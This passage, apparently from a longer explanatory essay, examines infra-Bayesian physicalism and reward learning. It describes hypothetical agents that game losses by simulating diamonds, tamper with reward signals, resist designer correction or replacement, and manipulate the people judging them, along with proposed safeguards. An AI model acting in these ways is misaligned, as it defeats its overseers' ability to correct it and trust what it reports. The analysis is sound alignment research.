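The rule against starting with gliders prevents an even easier solution. If the block could start with ten well-separated gliders, the agent would know without running anything that each one moves 250 cells diagonally in 1,000 turns. The bridge transform counts a computation as realized if the agent already knows its result, so the loss would be 0 whatever the agent did. The designer also has to count gliders on a later turn, because a partial history that covers only the first turn is always admissible.

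A more capable agent could cause the same problem on any board. Life's rule for a single turn has only 2⁹ = 512 possible inputs. An agent that knew all 512 results and could work out every consequence would know the future of every pattern, and would have no reason to do anything. Definition 3.3 is therefore useful only for agents that can't work out all those consequences. Ogren's example of a fact that such an agent would not know is the colour of one cell a million turns after a starting pattern that takes 12 gigabytes to describe.

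### One good board is enough

The loss depends only on the best history that the universe runs, so the agent needs only one simulation. Once the computer has found a board with ten gliders, the loss is 0 and nothing later can raise it. Two different boards with five gliders each would leave the loss at 0.5, because neither has ten.

If L counted gliders anywhere on the endless grid instead of in a limited square, running a single glider could earn credit for ten. Because the programs' inputs don't record where on the grid a block lies, a partial history could use the same computed region at ten distant places. Kosoy and Appel don't discuss this consequence of their definition. The designer can avoid it by counting gliders in a small square after many turns, so that the blocks that determine them overlap and the universe has to run all ten together.

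Other losses would give the agent a reason to run more simulations. Kosoy has said that a sum over programs would also satisfy the monotonicity principle, but that she and Appel used a minimum because it seemed less extreme. Suppose the loss starts at 1 and falls by 0.001 for each glider on each different board, until it reaches 0. The lamps' best board lowers it only to 0.994. A hundred boards with ten gliders each lower it to 0. If the loss were 1/(1 + the total number of gliders), the agent would always gain by running more boards.

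Under either of these losses, running the same board a hundred times is no better than running it once, because α doesn't record how often the universe runs a program, including the agent's own. Kosoy defended this feature to Filan by arguing that the number of copies of an AI isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms seem to run two copies, and presumably they still do if somebody moves them into the same room. It is much less clear how many copies are running on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, or on one with thicker wires.

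This removes the incentive to make exact copies, but not near copies. If the agent changes one cell in a corner of the starting block, the programs have a new input and the result counts as a new board. An agent whose goal is a sum over boards could therefore fill its computer with boards that hardly differ.

### Whether anything has gone wrong

The gliders in the computer are hard to call fake, because the lamps and the computer's memory both carry out Life's rule, and neither is more truly the Game of Life than the other. Diamonds are different, at least for anyone who wants to wear one or cut glass with it, because a simulated diamond can't be worn or cut glass outside the simulation.

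Kosoy accepts that the same reasoning applies to physical objects. She told Filan that a computationalist sees "no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing". Her physicalist paperclip maximiser wants the universe to run a simulation of physics that contains many paperclips. She acknowledged that people might object to this, but thought they might also find it liberating, because they would no longer have to ask what separates a simulated thing from an unsimulated one.

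Filan tested the view with two worlds. One runs on quantum mechanics and simulates a classical world, while the other runs on classical mechanics and contains a computer that simulates a quantum world. Kosoy agreed that the loss function can't really distinguish between them.

*Diamond maximizer* (Yudkowsky, 2015) poses the problem of specifying an agent that would create as much diamond material as possible if it had vast computing power. Yudkowsky chose diamonds to give the goal a clear physical definition. An agent that filled its computers with simulated diamonds would create no diamond material, so specifying such an agent would not solve the problem.

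Both sides can agree that the agent's observations were accurate, its loss function was intact, and the universe ran the computations that the loss function rewards. If the designer wanted physical diamonds on the tray, this is specification gaming, like the boat that circled for reward instead of finishing its race, but the agent succeeded if the designer believed that running the right computation is enough to make a diamond.

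The case for counting simulations is stronger when what we value is a person. Someone who denies that a simulated diamond is a diamond may still think that an exact simulation of a person thinks and feels. The loss still has to refer to the right program, though. As Ogren points out, running a person's brain on the sensory inputs of a kiss doesn't mean anyone else experienced kissing them. If we value friendship, we want the universe to run both friends, not one person with invented inputs. Kosoy suggests valuing a program for a whole society, including the interactions between its members, which would meet this requirement.

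If the loss is taken from the best history, an AI that values flourishing societies could bring it to 0 by simulating one, which may be easier than improving the lives of the people around it. The AI would then have no reason to care what happens to everyone else. This should worry computationalists too, because they think simulated people are as real as other people, not more real.

Kosoy and Appel discuss a similar problem for an AI that has learned its user's loss over a cellular automaton. They argue that the outcome would probably be close to the best one for the user. One exception is an AI that creates several disconnected worlds, at least one good and others bad. They think an AI usually has no incentive to do this, but a footnote in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* describes a case where it does. An AI seeking a compromise between several users might make a separate world for each, and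 one user's world might contain atrocities against a copy of another user. Simulations that take little compute seem to create a more ordinary version of the problem, in which the AI makes one good world and neglects the one it started in.

### Writing simulations out of the loss

The designer might try to exclude simulations by using Kosoy and Appel's idea of counting only copies in "baseline reality". For gliders, this would mean counting the board of lamps but not the one in the computer.

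The loss depends only on y and α. Suppose the agent runs a starting pattern on its lamps in one world and on its computer in another. If both worlds settle exactly the same facts about programs, they have the same α, so every loss function of this kind gives them the same value. To tell the two worlds apart, the designer has to find another computation that only one of them runs.

One approach is to count diamonds only if they lie on a tray, in a workshop, on a planet with a long history, so that the computer would have to simulate all of this too. The designer could also demand more physical detail, which would take more computing to simulate. A one-carat diamond weighs 0.2 grams and contains about 10²² carbon atoms. Simulating every atom would take an enormous amount of computing, while a real diamond needs no simulation. If the theory is detailed enough, making real diamonds might take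 fewer resources than any other way of lowering the loss.

Real diamonds might not count if the detailed theory used to define them differs from actual physics. A coarser theory reduces that risk but makes diamonds easier to simulate.

L could also assign a loss of 1 to every history that doesn't begin exactly as our universe did. If physics is deterministic, a simulation with the same beginning contains the same agent, which sees the same things and makes the same choices, so the simulated world has no more diamonds than the world outside it. This would work in principle, but the designer would need a complete description of the universe at some moment. Any detail left open would let the agent simulate a more convenient world, such as one where a delivery of diamonds was already on its way.

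Kosoy's proposed definition of learning offers a partial solution. It requires the agent to ignore the direct effect that computations in its own simulator have on its loss, so the agent gains nothing by simulating diamonds there. But simulations on other computers would still count, and the agent could build another computer to run them.

The designer could also define the loss over physical states instead of computations, but this would bring back bridge rules. Insisting on unsimulated diamonds can also go badly wrong. Suppose a robot defines diamonds in terms of atoms, and all its hypotheses describe worlds made of atoms. When it finds evidence of quantum mechanics, its best explanation may be that a giant computer made of atoms is simulating a quantum universe. The robot would then consider every diamond around it a worthless simulation. It might try to break out and turn the giant computer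 into diamonds, which a computationalist agent would have no reason to do.

### Simulations that make things worse

Under the monotonicity principle, extra simulations may waste the agent's time or electricity, but they can't be bad in themselves, even if they contain suffering.

For example, suppose a computer can run a simulation that contains both a happy society and a miserable one. The designer wants a loss of 0.6 if the miserable society runs, plus 0.4 if the happy one doesn't. The agent doesn't know the results of either program, and nothing it has observed depends on them. Its expected loss depends on which bridge transform it uses:

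| Action | Original bridge transform | Conservative bridge transform |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the simulation off | 1 | 0.4 |
| Run the simulation | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the original transform, the agent can't rule out that the miserable society is already running somewhere. Kosoy suggested to Filan that something below the level of quantum fields might encode many suffering humans. The agent assumes the worst, and exact copies don't count twice, so running the miserable society again seems to add no loss. The happy society lowers the expected loss from 1 to 0.6, so the agent runs the simulation. With the conservative transform, the agent concludes that neither society is running and leaves the simulation off.

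In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* about a year after its publication, Kosoy called the apparent conflict between monotonicity and human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she then knew of required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". The conservative transform, developed later, removes this conflict.

It also gives the agent a reason to be careful in how it investigates the world. Ogren discusses "mindcrime", harm done to minds by simulating them. An agent that wants to predict how someone would react to a painful event could use rough heuristics to narrow down the possibilities instead of fully simulating that person's mind. Ogren warns that too much fear of mindcrime might prevent the agent from learning, and suggests that the agent could disregard the problem on a single trusted computer.

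The conservative transform doesn't remove the incentive to run good simulations. The loss for gliders, like the selfish loss, gives each policy the same score under both transforms, so the agent still searches for ten gliders on its computer. The designer could add a penalty for programs that run on the computer but not on the lamps, such as the search program. But the agent could write a different search program, which the designer would also have to anticipate.

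## Whether tampering returns through the loss function itself

So far, the diamond robot's loss has referred to diamonds and stayed as the designer wrote it. But the robot might be able to edit its stored loss or influence the people it learns a loss from.

### Rewriting the stored loss

Kosoy and Appel's rule for comparing policies uses the agent's current loss function, though they don't discuss an agent that edits that function. Suppose the diamond robot considers replacing its loss function with one that always returns 0. It would then accept any outcome and might never make another diamond. Under its current function, an empty tray has a loss of 1 and working has a loss of 0.4, so the robot leaves the function alone. Current-reward-function agents do the same, as Everitt, Kumar and Hutter explain in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*.

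The AI researcher Michael Cohen calls this form of tampering a phantom problem for agents that plan with a model. In his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, he argues that an agent which already has its reward function doesn't need to model it, so it never considers changing it. This argument doesn't cover a physicalist agent, because its hypotheses describe a universe that contains its own program. Such an agent may know how to edit its loss function, but it has no direct reason to do so.

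For the same reason, the robot may resist its designer's corrections. Suppose the designer wants to replace its program at the start of the shift. The loss over hidden states gives credit only while the universe runs the agent's own program, and a program with a new goal or a new planner is a different program. A loss like the one for gliders leaves the agent out, so it doesn't matter which program makes the diamonds. The robot would assign these losses:

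| Replacement | Loss that requires the original program | Loss that leaves the agent out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A better planner that makes eight diamonds | 1 | 0.2 |
| A program that makes rubies instead | 1 | 1 |

With the first loss, the robot resists even a better planner that would produce more diamonds. With the second, it accepts the better planner but still resists a change of goal. If the designer wanted rubies instead, neither robot would help correct the mistake. Both resemble the agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid that walked around its user to avoid a correction.

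### When the goal arrives through observations

A designer who expects to make mistakes could leave the robot uncertain about its goal and let it learn. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant distinguish this from giving an agent a fixed utility function. Like Dewey's agents, an agent with a fixed function can use it to evaluate outcomes, including those in which it has tampered with the function. But a designer who can't write the function has to point the agent at values that exist somewhere else, such as in a person's mind. Demski and Garrabrant call this the problem of "stable pointers to value". The agent has to keep pursuing what the person values, even when changing the person or the evidence would be easier.

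Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that observations alone can't provide such a pointer. An agent that learns its goal from observations can never distinguish a message about the goal from what the message refers to. If people send a large reward because something about the world pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward pleased them.

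*The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article in The Conversation by the same researchers, explains the argument with a magic box. The box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera shows the number to an agent, which tries to maximize it. The box is magic so that we can ignore the difficulty of measuring how good the world is. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen was asked why nobody simply tells the agent to make the world better. He replied that there is no clear way to turn that instruction into a program that selects actions accordingly.

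The agent's past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. To find out which one determines its reward, the agent can put a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, so the agent rejects the hypothesis that reward follows the box and starts maximising what the camera sees. No result could have led it to reject the camera instead, because even if people noticed the paper and changed the number to 0, the camera would see the 0.

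Cohen's essay defends six assumptions behind the argument, which we can paraphrase as follows:

1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking of hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and usually acts rationally on them.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical signal.
4. It can test that hypothesis cheaply, whichever hypothesis is true.
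5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions give the agent a reason to control its signal, and the last two make it likely to succeed. Cohen and colleagues conclude from this that a sufficiently powerful agent would leave no energy for people, because it could always use more to make its camera a little safer.

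The third assumption is easy to satisfy. Suppose the diamond robot has 100 turns and doesn't know whether its goal is diamonds on the tray or diamonds in the camera image. Working earns 0.6 per turn under either goal. If the goal is the tray, the robot loses 0.6 by holding up the picture for one turn. If the goal is the image, it learns that it can earn 1 on every turn, which is 40 more in total than it would earn by working. The test is therefore worthwhile if the robot thinks the probability that its goal is the image is above about 1.5%.

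Turner's argument that trained agents may not pursue reward also applies here. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing it. For example, an agent that is constantly given new video games, and plays each one 50 times, has to work out what produces reward and then do it. Cohen argues that an agent that has found this strategy useful in games should at least consider it elsewhere. One commenter objects that an agent could work out where reward comes from without seeking it, as a monk might. Cohen's example shows that a capable agent needs to be able to pursue reward, but it doesn't show that reward will be its aim outside the games.

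### Which assumptions a physicalist agent meets

A physicalist agent whose designer wrote its loss avoids this argument, because it doesn't learn its goal from observations. Cohen allows for a similar exception in people. If evolution has written many of our goals directly into our brains, we don't receive those goals as a signal we could intercept.

However, Cohen doubts that designers could do the same for an agent in the real world. A reward function over actions and observations would have to contain a program that infers what every possible sequence of observations implies about the world. With a loss over computations, the bridge transform performs part of this inference, but the designer still has to specify which computations are valuable, and nobody knows how to do that for a good society.

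Suppose the designer therefore lets a physicalist agent learn its loss from rewards. Nothing in IBP prevents the agent from thinking of the relevant hypotheses, requires it to give up much to test them, or weakens it in a contest with people, so it can still meet assumptions 1, 4, 5 and 6. Whether it meets assumptions 2 and 3 depends on how the designer represents uncertainty about the loss, which the original theory treats as fixed.

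Assumption 2 could fail if this uncertainty is Knightian, because the robot would then judge each plan by its worst case. Working for all 100 turns gives an average loss of 0.4 under either goal. Trying the picture for one turn gives a loss of 0 if the goal is the image and 0.406 if it is the tray. Its worst case is higher than 0.4, so the robot never tries the picture. Cohen also describes a pessimistic agent as an exception to this assumption. But the robot's caution would also deter it from useful experiments, such as spending a turn asking the designer what to make. And if the designer gives the two goals ordinary probabilities, the 1.5% threshold applies again.

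A physicalist agent may meet Assumption 3 even more easily. Cohen accepts that some narrow agents are biased against the hypothesis that reward comes from the physical signal. For an agent that has only seen chessboards, "reward comes from winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than one involving the Earth, a computer and a memory cell. A physicalist agent lacks this protection because its hypotheses already describe the universe that contains its computer.

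A preference for short loss functions could favour tampering. A loss for diamonds must include a theory of physics and a definition of "diamond", whereas a selfish loss must include only the robot's own program and a rule for reading the reward in its input. The selfish loss may therefore start with a higher probability, and no reward the robot receives can be evidence against it. A robot that learned this loss would use the delusion box.

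### Learning a goal from someone's behaviour

People could let an agent infer their goal from their behaviour instead of sending it rewards. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person and an agent share a goal that only the person knows. The agent treats the person's behaviour as evidence about the goal and gets no credit for the observations themselves. Tom Everitt, working with Victoria Krakovna, constructed a small example in which the agent still wireheads, although some researchers had hoped this approach would prevent it.

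The example has two states. In the first, the agent observes the person's actions correctly, and in the second it doesn't. On each turn, the agent can choose either state or let the person decide. The person prefers the first state and has two possible actions. In the first state, both actions have the same effect, so the agent can't learn from them which state the person prefers. In the second state, the person tries to return to the first, but the agent's faulty sensors report the opposite action.

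The agent assumes that its observations are correct unless it has evidence otherwise, so it concludes that the person prefers the second state. Once it has finished learning, it chooses that state every turn and ignores the person's attempts to leave.

One commenter suggested that the problem arises because the agent can reach the second state from the first but the person can't. Everitt replied that the agent could also end up there by chance, as long as it could then force itself to stay. Another commenter thought it would be more natural for the person to behave irrationally than for the agent to misread a rational person. Everitt agreed that drugs or propaganda could produce a similar case, but he wanted an example in which the agent wireheads itself rather than the person. He also thought the agent might do better if it waited for several sources of evidence to agree, but a group of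 faulty states that supported one another could still mislead it.

The agent in this example doesn't know that its evidence is false. A physicalist agent could make the same mistake if it trusted a faulty report of what someone did. A description of its sensors as part of the physical world might help it notice the fault, but defining its loss over computations wouldn't.

### Treating reward as evidence

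An agent that learns a goal can also have a reason to corrupt its evidence about that goal. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows how this happens and proposes a way to prevent it. The agent in the paper treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to reach states that score highly on that function.

The agent takes one action, which leads to a state s. Someone who knows the true utility function issues the correct reward for s, but the agent may have altered the signal, so the reward r that it sees can be different. The agent has two sets of beliefs:

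- B gives the probability of reaching each state and of seeing each reward there.
- C gives the probability that each candidate utility function u is the true one. It therefore also gives the probability, C(r | s), that r is the correct reward for s.

The value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × B(r | s) × C(u | s, r) × u(s)

where the sum runs over all states, rewards and utility functions. C(u | s, r) is the probability the agent would give to u after seeing r in state s.

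This isn't enough to prevent tampering. In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess-playing agent can reach a neutral position or lose the game. It considers two utility functions:

| | Probability | Neutral position | Lost game |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ (true) | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| u₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent could lose on purpose and alter its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only u₂ gives a lost game a reward of 1, so the agent would then become certain of u₂. Losing therefore has a value of 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position. The agent chooses to lose because it can create evidence for a goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter prove that this agent always gives actions the same values as an ordinary reward maximiser, so treating reward as evidence makes no difference by itself.

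They therefore add a restriction. The agent may take an action only if, for every state it might lead to and every reward r,

B(r | s) = C(r | s).

The agent can take an action only if the probability of seeing each reward equals the probability that it is the correct one. For a lost game, C assigns a probability of 1/3 to a reward of 1. If the agent has fixed its sensor at 1, B assigns that reward a probability of 1. These probabilities differ, so the agent can't take the action.

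Theorem 14 states that, for the actions that remain, the value simplifies to

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s).

The agent now judges each state by its current beliefs about the utility function instead of by the reward, so it gains nothing by planning to change those beliefs. Losing without tampering is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't change your estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing some should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes breaks this rule, because you know in advance what you will see.

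*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) studies agents that already have values while they learn others. An agent's current values can give it a reason to manipulate what it learns next. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes an algorithm that asks a user for a password and is rewarded when the user enters it correctly, so it has a reason to tell the user the password. Such manipulation is impossible if the learning process is "uninfluenceable", in which case learning the reward function is like ordinary Bayesian updating.

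### What the restriction requires

The designer doesn't have to list every way of tampering, or find the part of the agent's model that represents whether its sensors work. But B and C must agree whenever the signal is intact. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few states where the designer is sure the agent hasn't tampered, and choosing C to match the agent's predictions in those states.

The experiment used a world with 20 states, combining five ordinary states with four versions of the reward signal. One version left the reward alone, one reversed its sign, and the others fixed it at −3 or 3. A reward maximiser always chose a state where the signal was fixed at 3. The restricted agent considered ten utility functions, and needed two trustworthy states to work out C accurately. Under most settings, the only actions it could take were those that left the signal alone. This supports the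 theory, but the designers chose both the utility functions and the trustworthy states, which would be much harder to do in the real world.

The agent can also tamper by accident. In the neutral chess position, both utility functions give a reward of 0, so a sensor fixed at 0 satisfies the restriction. Everitt and Hutter expect this to be rare, because tampering usually takes deliberate effort and the agent has no reason to make that effort. The theorem also doesn't rule out tampering by others. If a visitor covers the diamond robot's camera with the picture and the robot can't remove it, the robot may have no permitted action, although Everitt and Hutter assume there is always at least one.

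Whether the restriction answers Cohen and colleagues depends on what the agent can already predict. Suppose the diamond robot gives a probability of 0.9 to the goal of diamonds on the tray and 0.1 to the goal of diamonds in the image. If it holds up the picture, the probability that 1 is the correct reward is 0.1. There are two cases:

- The robot already understands its camera and scoring program, so it is certain of seeing a reward of 1. The probabilities differ, and the restriction forbids the picture.
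- The robot still has to learn where its rewards come from, and predicts them using the same two hypotheses. The probability of seeing a reward of 1 is then also 0.1, so the restriction allows the picture. If the robot tries it and sees a 1, it will become certain that its goal is the image.

In the second case, the picture is worth 0.1 on a single turn and working is worth 0.6, so the robot works. If it had 100 turns, it would try the picture for the reason Cohen gives. The theorem covers only one action and one reward, and Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences for future work.

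A physicalist agent that knows how its camera works would be in the first case. Its physical knowledge could then help, but only if combined with a restriction that IBP doesn't include.

### Changing the people who judge

Even if the reward signal is intact, an agent may be able to change the people who decide what the reward should be, for example by threatening them or making them easier to please. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) calls this corrupting the reward generator and proposes a way to discourage it.

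Hibbard's agent learns a model of the world that includes people, and uses it to simulate how they would value a given history. If the designer has the agent use people's values as they change over time, it learns from those changes but also has a reason to cause them. If the designer has it use everyone's values at one fixed time, it can't gain by changing people. But the designer would want to move that time forward occasionally, and the agent might rewrite itself to prevent this.

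Hibbard's solution is to score an action by the values people held just before it, but to score it 0 if it seems to have raised the values they assign. To check this, the agent compares how people before and after the action would value the same history, so any difference must come from a change in the people.

Suppose people would have valued the history at 0.5 before the action, and would value it at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on the three turns afterwards. The differences are −0.3, 0 and 0.2. Hibbard offers three possible tests:

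- No difference may be above 0. The action fails because of the 0.2.
- The sum of the differences may not be above 0. The action passes because the sum is −0.1.
- The sum may not be above 0 after multiplying the first difference by 1, the second by 2 and so on. The action fails because the result is −0.3 + 0 + 0.6 = 0.3.

The third test gives more weight to lasting changes, and the second allows an action to make people easier to please later if they are harder to please at first. None of the tests distinguishes manipulation from honest persuasion. If the robot truthfully explained a new use for diamonds and people came to value them more, it could also score 0.

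These scores apply to actions the agent has already taken, so it has to learn to avoid similar ones in future. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the agent will always learn this, and suggests estimating the probability instead. An estimate would offer little reassurance if the agent's first successful manipulation were irreversible.

### Finding the user among the running programs

In Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation proposal, the AI tries to identify the user as a program that the universe runs, infer that program's loss, and adopt it as its goal. In an early version, the AI works out which programs running under each hypothesis are agents, and what they want. It then looks for its "precursors", the agents that could have prevented its own program from running, and tries to identify the user among them, for example by finding the one whose observations depend most closely on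 the AI's actions. If this worked, the AI would gain nothing by faking rewards or making the user easier to please, because its goal would come from the user as they were before the AI could change them. This would also address Cohen and colleagues' problem, since the designer would have defined the goal as the user's loss rather than any signal the user sends. But the AI could still identify the wrong program or misunderstand what the user wants, and once it was confident in its answer, it would accept correction only as far as the inferred loss required. Kosoy acknowledges that the definition of a precursor may have major flaws, and had no concrete plan for distinguishing humans from other agents. No one has proved that the proposal works or tested it experimentally.
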